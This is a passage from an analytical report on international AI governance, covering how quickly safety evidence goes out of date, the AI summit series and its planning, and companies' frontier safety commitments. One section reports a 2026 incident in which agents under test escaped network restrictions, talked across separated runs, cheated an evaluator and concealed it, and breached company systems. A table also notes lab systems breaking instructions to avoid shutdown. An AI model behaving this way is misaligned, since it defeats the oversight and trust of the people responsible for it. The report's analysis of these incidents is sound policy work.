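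Triggers reduce the downsides of acting early, but legislators still have to choose them with little evidence and may choose badly. Somebody also has to notice when the event occurs. The UN Panel points out that developers currently define their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. And because some abilities appear suddenly as models improve, a trigger has to be set well below the dangerous level. A review date would help with badly chosen triggers, which would lapse if nobody renewed them after, say, two years. For the other two problems, governments need testers who can check independently and often whether the trigger has been met.

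### How quickly findings go out of date

How often AI systems need testing and how soon a report needs replacing depend on the speed of AI progress. The most widely used measure of that progress is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert.

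If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. METR (2026) found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in its original data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's newer estimate of about 3.6 months. The table shows how much longer the tasks become as a report's evidence ages.

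| Age of the evidence | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 15 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |

Just before the next edition appears, a yearly report therefore describes agents that can handle tasks only a third as long as current agents can, or a tenth as long at the faster pace. In practice the gap is wider because authors have to stop collecting evidence before they publish. The 2026 Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. If the next edition appears in February 2027, some readers will be relying on evidence that is 14 months old.

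The same arithmetic applies to triggers based on task length. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a government tests models once a year, a model could reach ten times the trigger before anyone finds out. With a test every three months, it would reach less than twice the trigger.

METR's measure covers largely software tasks, so a tenfold increase does not mean that AI has become ten times better at planning a laboratory experiment or advising a patient. Bengio and colleagues add that the tasks behind the seven-month trend lack many difficulties of real software work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. The estimates for long tasks are also less certain because, in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It described its confidence intervals as very wide and the trend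 as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. An author who needs a single line for ministers could write that the length of software task AI can finish is growing by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, and that nobody has an equally good figure for most other work.

### Updates between editions

The Safety Report addressed this problem with two key updates in late 2025. Each covered only some of the full report's topics, so reviewers had much less to check. But the updates came nine and ten months after the first edition. Doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown to about 2.5 times its earlier length by then.

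Updating one subject at a time can mislead readers who assume the rest of the report is equally current. Someone who read the October update on capabilities beside the January chapter on biological weapons combined evidence from two generations of models. Authors could print the date of the newest evidence at the start of each chapter, as well as one date for the whole report.

The first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), examines a single incident. According to the brief's web page, the incident took place between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They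 also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps.

The Panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It also found that such failures can cross company and national borders, and that no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

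The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It made no recommendations, but it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might consider. According to the Panel's press release, the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. The Panel also did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable. This approach is sensible for a risk with one prominent case and no reliable base rate, because any percentage would have looked more precise than the evidence allowed, and saying nothing about the future might have reassured people for no good reason.

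#### The dispute over the cause

Critics accept that the breach happened but reject the Panel's explanation. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief. They object that the Panel treats the breach mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions, when it should have looked harder at how the company supervised its tests. They argue that the Panel has presented corporate misconduct as a technical problem and neglected legal liability.

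A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that if investigators concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions, they may end up building the company's defence for it.

The Panel acknowledged the company's part by giving the neglected security practices as the immediate lesson. In the press release, Bengio also said that loss of control could occur if an agent has a goal its makers did not intend, the agent is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its environment stops it. OpenAI controlled the environment and had trained the agents, so a finding of misalignment does not clear the company of responsibility. But the critics are right that some of the Panel's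 language goes beyond what anyone can observe. A log can show that an agent broke an instruction and then hid the evidence, but the claim that it did so "knowingly", in pursuit of a goal of its own, is an inference about what was happening inside the model.

Such a brief could set out the recorded events first, then each explanation, then the evidence that would help to separate them. Researchers could, for example, put the same agents in a properly isolated network to see whether they still try to get out, and put agents with different training in the original environment. Training would look like the more important cause if only the original agents misbehaved there, and the environment would if all of them did.

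### How the 2023 discussion paper has aged

The British discussion paper for the Bletchley summit is three years old, so it is a good test of which kinds of statement last. The table compares five of its claims with later evidence.

| Subject | UK government, October 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | They "often get stuck in loops and cannot self-correct" | They reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks but still make basic errors | The length of certain software tasks they can complete doubles every four to seven months | The best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on newer software tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues |
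| Cyberattacks | Current models give attackers limited help; future ones may attack on their own | Criminals and state-associated attackers actively use AI | Criminals' use of AI is documented | Agents under test have compromised parts of two companies' systems without step-by-step human direction |
| Biology | It is unclear whether AI adds anything to tools such as web search | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that models would help novices make weapons | Advanced abilities may let novices misuse AI in biotechnology | Unsettled |
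| Loss of control | The catastrophic form is "hypothetical and hotly disputed" | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | In laboratories, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown | A real incident has combined the three conditions that worried researchers; the catastrophic form has not occurred |
| Outlook to 2030 | Rapid progress is likely for several years | Anything from stagnation to rapid acceleration is plausible | Progress is rapid and, in some areas, accelerating | The time horizon on software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months |

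The claim about agents was accurate when officials wrote it, but it went out of date fastest. It described "today's" agents, and later readers could easily have taken it for a lasting limit. The UK government guarded against this with a list, still worth reading, of ways developers might overcome the weakness, including better software around the model and more training data on long tasks.

The paper's prediction about cyberattacks came true, but it deserves only modest credit because it was almost impossible to get wrong. Officials wrote that future systems "may" carry out attacks autonomously, without giving a date or a probability. The agents in the 2026 incident were also being trained and tested for cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary office assistant would behave. The paper's larger question, whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, was still open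 when Bengio and colleagues reviewed it in 2026.

The passage on biology has held up best because it specified which evidence was missing. Studies had not yet compared people who used AI with people who used only existing tools such as web search. A research funder could have commissioned that comparison from the passage's description. By 2025 developers were acting on the possibility of danger rather than a measurement of it. Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to assess how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, hinder would-be attackers.

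People are most likely to misquote the claim about loss of control. Officials used "hypothetical" for a catastrophe in which AI systems gain control over something like military or financial systems, not for every form of loss of control. That catastrophe has still not happened. They also wrote that existing systems had some basic abilities that could be used to reduce human control. The evidence for the steps that might lead to such a catastrophe has since changed. In 2023 officials could cite unintended goals in laboratory experiments, and by September 2026 the UN Panel could cite agents that had broken into a real company's systems.

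The comparison is harder because the two reports define loss of control differently. The International AI Safety Report defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. An incident that engineers eventually stop cannot meet the Safety Report's definition, but it might meet the Panel's while it lasts. A journalist comparing the two could announce that loss of control had gone from impossible to real within seven months, when part of the change was in the wording. Authors who depart from an earlier report's definition should say so and explain what difference it makes.

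It is too early to judge whether the outlook to 2030 is right. The UK government published separate scenarios for that year as an annex to the paper, and the OECD prepared four for the 2026 Safety Report. Scenarios describe several possible futures without predicting which will happen, but later evidence can make some of them less plausible. In the OECD's most pessimistic scenario for AI progress, systems in 2030 can quickly do various tasks that take people hours, though not reliably. On software tasks, the best public models had already reached that level by November 2026.

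In a faster OECD scenario, AI systems in 2030 can complete many professional tasks that take people a month, or about 167 working hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, METR's headline time horizon would reach that length around September 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, or around June 2028 if it doubled every seven, both well before 2030. But that measure requires success in only half of attempts. The OECD scenario also has AI systems dealing with a range of people and learning on the job, and completing longer software tasks is weak evidence that they will be able to do either.

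## Planning and running an AI summit

Scientists who write reports leave the decisions to governments, which tend to put them off until somebody sets a date. Because a summit has a fixed date, officials have to finish a text before their ministers arrive, and companies have to decide what they are willing to promise in public. Nobody planned the AI summits as a series, so each host has had to work out from scratch whom to invite, what to discuss and who should do the work.

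Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues broke this problem down into five choices. One of them, Henry de Zoete, had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley and was one of its negotiators for Seoul. Two others worked for Google DeepMind, which matters because the group recommends giving leading AI companies a place in the core meetings.

### The five choices

| Choice | Options | Recommendation | Practice so far |
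|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation; competing bids; turns by region; joint hosts | Regions take turns, and countries within the region bid | Informal agreement between governments |
| Secretariat | The host's own staff; a small team that stays on between summits; a permanent independent office | A small team that stays on | The host's own staff |
| Participants | Host decides; fixed membership; core group plus guests; open to all countries | Two tracks, one for a core group and one for a wider group | Host decides |
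| Agenda | Host decides; parallel working groups; three successive hosts plan together; steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together, with a committee of core members | Host decides; France added working groups |
| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting | Gaps of about 7, 9, 12 and 16 months |

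A fixed rotation of hosts, as in the G7, lets everyone know years ahead who will host next, but the turn may fall to a government with little money or interest. Countries that bid to host, as they do for the UN climate conferences, have usually thought about the cost, but rich countries have an advantage. Joint hosts can share the work, as Britain and South Korea did for the Seoul summit, but they may reach deadlock. Velasco and colleagues propose choosing each host two years ahead. They also favour neutral venues, so that rival AI powers will attend.

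Their own rules work against that last aim. Only members of the core group could bid, and the 16 likely members they name include no country in Africa or Latin America. The list also omits Switzerland, so the rules would have excluded Geneva, one of the most neutral venues available. The actual process was looser. The Swiss government announced its plan to host in June 2025, worked closely with India on it, and waited for a final decision in New Delhi in February 2026, 16 months before the event. The United Arab Emirates, which Digital Watch named at the same time as the host for 2028, has had more than the recommended notice.

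A secretariat is the office that handles invitations, drafts and records. When the host's own staff do this, they can adapt quickly to what their leader wants, but much of what they learn is lost when the summit ends. A permanent office would keep track of every promise, but it would need funding and a host institution. Choosing that institution is political. China, for instance, is not a member of the OECD, so it might distrust an office there. Velasco and colleagues therefore suggest a small team that stays on from one summit to the next and grows only if the work does. If an organiser can't afford even that, a written handover with contacts, old drafts and a list of open promises would save the next host weeks of work.

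The choice of participants is the hardest of the five because it affects all the others. Inviting every country protects the summit from being called a rich countries' club, but a text that everyone accepts may contain very little. A small group can agree on more but has less legitimacy. Under the proposed two tracks, a core group would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI, while a much larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public. Countries would qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, their authority over leading developers, their concentration of experts or their regulation. The proposed members include both China and the United States. Leading companies would also join, perhaps as observers. Velasco and colleagues warn against relying too much on the network of AI safety institutes instead, because China does not belong to it.

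A host that sets the agenda alone has a strong reason to make the summit succeed, but it can also drop whatever the previous host started. Under a proposed remedy, the previous, current and next hosts would agree on a shared programme, much as three successive presidencies of the Council of the EU do for 18 months at a time. A committee of core members would decide what to discuss about advanced AI, while the host would choose the wider topics and make the final decision on what the summit announces. No host has yet accepted such an elaborate arrangement, but two governments can get part of the benefit by agreeing on one shared agenda item.

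Velasco and colleagues wrote when summits were meant to take place about every six months, and they worried that hosts would run out of substance. They preferred one large summit a year, with ministers and technical experts from the core group meeting in between to check progress on earlier promises and discuss the latest scientific report. The gaps between summits have since grown longer, but the interim meetings have not taken place.

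### From first objectives to final text

Britain had little time to organise the Bletchley summit, and the summit's sequence of documents is still a useful model. The dates come from the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

1. On 4 September, officials published five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international cooperation, measures for companies, joint research, and examples of AI used for good.
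2. Before the summit, they consulted a wider group through the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association.
3. On 25 October, they published the discussion paper on frontier AI. Two days later came a guide to safety practices, and seven developers published their own safety policies.
4. On 1 November, the countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. About 150 people took part in the summit over its two days, and the organisers published the main themes of the first day's discussions that evening.
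5. On 2 November, a smaller group of leaders met company executives and representatives of civil society. Governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing new models, and Britain published its summary as chair.

The declaration came out on the first day, so officials must have settled its wording beforehand. Anyone who wanted to change it had to reach the negotiators in September or October, before the roundtables began. The negotiators are usually "sherpas", the personal representatives of heads of government. A company or charity invited to a summit should therefore ask when the sherpas will circulate a draft and who may comment on it.

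Britain invited 27 countries and the EU to the ministerial meeting, and all of them endorsed the declaration, as did Britain. Only some of them joined the leaders' session on the second day. China endorsed the general declaration on the first day but was not a party to the more specific testing plan on the second. By holding two meetings, the hosts got broad support for the declaration and firmer promises on testing from a smaller group.

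A chair's summary does not need participants' consent, so it can include ideas that would be cut from a negotiated text. Britain's summary contains eight such ideas. For example, some participants suggested that governments should presume a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and that testing should start during training. Others proposed limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its users. The wording of a summary indicates how much support an idea had. "Participants agreed" means there was a consensus, at least as the host understood it, while "it was suggested" may refer to a single speaker.

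### What the four summits produced

Bletchley's most durable result was the International AI Safety Report, which had a named person in charge. Britain also launched its AI safety institute and, with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, announced an £80 million programme on AI for international development, focused on Africa. In the summit's declaration, governments as different as China, the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm.

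The Seoul summit was smaller in scope and drew lower-ranking attendees, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM, May 2026). The leaders met online, and ten countries and the EU endorsed their declaration, which supported cooperation between safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then issued a separate statement committing to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. China did not join it. The summit is now best known for the safety promises that 16 companies made there.

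According to BAKOM, France shifted the focus of the Paris summit from risks towards measures for using AI in the public interest, and also used the summit to present itself as a centre of innovation. The hosts launched a foundation for public-interest AI. Their statement, whose supporters included China and India, called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, with attention to jobs, energy use and market concentration.

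The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for what look like opposite reasons. The American reasons have to be inferred from Vice President Vance's speech at the summit. He said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A tougher text might have won over Britain but would probably have made American support even less likely.

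A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the declaration's seven themes, which include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and trusted systems. Companies made two voluntary commitments alongside it, including one to study how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The American and Chinese signatures are weak evidence of whether the two governments agree on frontier risks, because the declaration commits them to so little.

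#### Why the New Delhi totals differ

Published totals of endorsements for the New Delhi Declaration range from 86 to 92, and most are correct for their date and for what they count. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the total as 86 countries and two international organisations at the close of the summit. Some journalists reported this as 88 countries. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total at 91, although its headline also counts the organisations as nations. The Indian foreign ministry's list of 92 names includes 90 countries, one more than those reports account for. The "more than 90" in CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) is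 consistent with either of the later totals.

The headline of The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gives a lower figure than the article itself, which quotes the official 88. The article also reports that about 118 countries took part in the summit, so at least 28 of them are not on the foreign ministry's list. Using the total as a measure of support requires separating countries from organisations and stating how many countries attended without endorsing.

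### From safety to adoption and development

The summits' titles changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. The declaration adopted in New Delhi at the AI Impact Summit (2026) begins with the belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Bletchley's signatories also mentioned benefits, but mainly as the reason for making AI safe.

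There is a good case for the change, because most countries do not build frontier models and will not do so soon, but their people will work with them, compete with them and suffer when they fail. According to the UK government, participants at Bletchley had already pointed out that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects strongly. A health minister has no say over how a company in California trains its model, but can decide whether hospitals use it, who pays for the computing power and whether it works in the local language. If a summit covers none of these decisions, the minister has little reason to attend or to carry out what others agree.

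The case against, as Velasco and colleagues argue, is that no other forum is dedicated to the most capable systems, because the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all deal with AI in general. That is still true. The UN has since held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but its subject is even broader. The institutes in the Network do concentrate on advanced models, but they cannot make promises on behalf of heads of government. General topics such as online misinformation also bring in many more companies and old disputes about social media.

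The summit agendas on frontier risks and development overlap more than their supporters sometimes admit. Countries without frontier developers have a direct interest in the testing that the early summits promised, because they have fewer people to repair a hospital network after a cyberattack and cannot order a foreign company to withdraw its model. A government also needs computing power and trained staff to test or regulate models, and help with both belongs under "development".

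The two tracks do compete for senior ministers' time. Velasco and colleagues considered a compromise in which a summit would cover the risks and benefits of advanced AI but leave out general AI policy. Their two-track proposal goes further towards France's model, but would keep the political negotiation in the core track. Leaders might attend the track with the investment announcements and send deputies to the one about loss of control. An organiser could reduce this risk by holding the session on severe risks first and requiring delegates of the same rank in both tracks.

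### How a summit fails, and the signs

Some summits end in open disagreement, as the Paris summit partly did. More often, a summit's failure is hard to see at the time because everyone has signed something.

A summit text is too general if an outsider could not tell a year later whether a signatory had kept its commitments. On the second day at Bletchley, governments committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop "appropriate" state-led evaluation, according to the UK government's record. Arguably, a country that tests no models has kept that commitment. The text could instead have required each government to publish by 1 June a list of the models it had tested and the month of each test. Some governments would have refused, but journalists could have quickly checked whether the others had complied. Organisers who need a long list of signatories can put such a clause in a separate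 document for willing governments.

Summit promises also tend to get lost when the host changes. The ministers at Seoul wanted proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the French summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. Participants at Bletchley agreed to return to their more ambitious ideas at the summits in South Korea and France. One was a presumption that untested models are dangerous, which no later summit declaration has adopted. Participants may have had good reasons to drop it, but nobody had to give any because no one was responsible for keeping a list of promises. A new declaration that welcomes or notes earlier commitments without reporting what became of each is a sign of this problem. A host can prevent it by opening the summit with a short written account of every promise from the last one, marked as kept, broken or abandoned.

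When invitations go out late, delegations arrive without authority to agree to anything, or a government sends its ambassador because the minister's diary is full. Britain published its objectives 58 days before the Bletchley summit opened, but its discussion paper only seven days before. A ministry with a single official for all digital policy probably cannot review such a paper in a week, though one with a team of AI specialists can. Formal approval, such as the European Commission needed from member states before the Paris summit, takes even longer. Organisers can estimate how much notice to give by asking the slowest government they want to invite how long its approval takes.

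Civil society groups can attend a summit without having any influence on its outcome. Shortly before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Some civil society groups did take part in roundtables, but they could not influence the declaration because governments had already finished it. Velasco and colleagues raise a similar concern about steering committees whose outside members are only token participants. Outsiders can judge whether a host took such groups seriously by comparing the first public draft of a declaration with the final text and looking for changes the groups requested. They cannot do this if the host never published a draft.

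### Plans for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre. Its theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", combines the two agendas. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications gives equal priority to prosperity for all and to trustworthy, safe use of AI, and has left the framework open enough to take account of new developments. Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of overall coordination. The environment, transport, energy and communications ministry leads the preparations, with help from the foreign and economics ministries.

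The government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It will accept sponsors, but their money will not influence the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Outsiders could more easily judge whether this is true if the organisers published each sponsor's name and contribution before the summit.

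The Swiss started consulting much earlier than the British did. Officials helped to run a roundtable on 1 April 2026, almost 15 months before the summit, and an online call for ideas had drawn 55 submissions by the time GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) was published. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. These events give outside groups a chance to comment before diplomats settle the text, but they do not replace an interim meeting of the core governments, because nobody at the events can commit a country to anything.

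At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition and called for processes that genuinely involve all the groups concerned. Others can also judge the summit process by that standard. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants to make the participation of developing countries one of its main subjects.

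Rösti is more cautious about regulation. Two days after that speech, he welcomed international governance of AI provided that it is "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). In September he told a business audience in Bern that the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026). Every host wants a return on its spending, as France did, but a government courting AI companies as investors may find it awkward to press them for promises they would rather not make.

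Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that members from all groups in the Swiss parliament wanted global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit. The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues asked the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The government opposed their motion in November, though it shared some of their concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

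The government has been more receptive to a second motion, which has sponsors in every parliamentary group and asks for a more ambitious summit with matching funding. Andrey (2026) writes in *Parldigi direkt* that the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member and one of the motion's sponsors, wants two results from Geneva: an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy and large banks, and standards with independent laboratories to test models. He proposes that Switzerland's national cybersecurity testing institute become one of those laboratories. Governments are unlikely to negotiate the first by June, but they could start on the second without a treaty by agreeing which tests to run and whose results they will accept.

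## Obtaining safety commitments from companies and checking them

A summit is a good time to ask companies for safety commitments, because refusing in front of ministers and journalists is embarrassing. Checking later whether companies kept those commitments is harder, and the difficulty depends largely on their wording.

Outsiders can check a company's promise if it specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, if it requires published evidence, and if someone outside the company is responsible for checking. "We will test our models responsibly" meets only the first of these five conditions. A company would meet all five by promising to publish the results of its tests for biological-weapons risks within 30 days of each model release, and by naming a university that will report every June on whether it did.

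Four developers made an early commitment at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's institute the agreed access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British government about this, a spokesperson replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

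### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu AI is Chinese, although China's government did not join the ministers' statement at the same summit. More companies had signed the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

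The table applies the test to the main promises in the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces.

| Promise | Date | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on severe risks | The Paris summit, February 2025 | Whether the document exists |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company chose them and give examples | Same | Whether the framework contains all three |
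| Assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is | None | Only the results that the company publishes or lets others reproduce |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | None | Very little, because the company judges both the risk and the safeguards |
| Explain changes of approach publicly, with reasons | When the change happens | Whether an explanation accompanies each new version |
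| Be open about how the company carries out these promises | None | Whatever the company does not withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | None | Whether there is an answer, though "they don't" would be enough |

#### Who published, and when

Ten of the original 16 companies kept their promise to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists them along with two later signatories, Magic and Nvidia. It also names six signatories that had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI from the original group, and 01.AI and MiniMax from the later one. IBM and Samsung appear on neither list, so checking even this simple promise still requires looking up those two companies individually.

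Many companies published their frameworks shortly before the deadline or after it. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. That suggests only about five had one when 2025 began, less than six weeks before the deadline. Meta published its framework on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft that month and finished its framework in August. The Seoul text does not specify whether a draft counts.

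#### Thresholds

The signatories agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Most frameworks make this difficult. Companies typically write that a model must not give "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without saying how much help is meaningful. One exception is OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check whether this had happened.

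Companies are also reluctant to explain how they chose their thresholds, although they promised in Seoul to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no such explanation in OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind wrote that it identifies its thresholds through "ongoing analysis" but gave no details.

The meaning of "threshold" has also weakened. At Seoul it meant the point at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, describes it in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as the point at which a model deserves "deeper inspection" and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Under that definition, a company can still release a model that crosses the threshold after inspecting it more closely.

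#### The promise not to deploy

The strongest promise companies made at Seoul is the hardest to check. A company can shelve a dangerous model without the public knowing. If it releases the model instead, it will say its safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders will rarely have the evidence to dispute this.

Several companies have also made their promises depend on what their rivals do. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a competitor's dangerous abilities might not have counted. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It said it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Such clauses respond to a real commercial problem, because a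 careful company may lose customers to a careless one without making the world any safer. But if every company sets its safeguards by what the others do, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It published its reasons at length, which satisfies the Seoul promise to explain changes. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the promise not to deploy, because the Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that the same text allows companies' approaches to "evolve".

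#### Changes without reasons

Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study by Stelling and colleagues, who found weaker wording without a clear justification in both. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the pace of 2020–2024. In the next version, it removed the figure and referred to "historical rates". An outsider with data on the pace of research could have tested the first version but not the second. The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers no longer know who decides.

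xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework. It had committed to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, and now it "may notify" them. The timing invites suspicion. The February draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4, whose abilities on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published the final framework without them. Since the earlier document was a draft, xAI did not necessarily break a promise. It did break another one by releasing Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, after committing to share such results.

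### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

To compare companies' safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored all twelve on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking to frontier AI.

The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

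- Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements trigger which safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, from protecting a model's weights against theft to monitoring its use after release.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

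A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention it and 100% if its commitment is exemplary, with possible scores of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% in between. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything for consistency. The team published its reasoning and any relevant quotation for each of the 780 scores.

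| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
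| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

#### One score worked by hand

OpenAI had the highest score for risk identification, at 32%. That score has three parts:

1. Known risks count for 40%. OpenAI scored 75% for covering the main risks in the research literature and 50% for explaining what it left out. The two count equally, which gives 62.5%.
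2. The search for unknown risks counts for 20%. OpenAI scored 0%.
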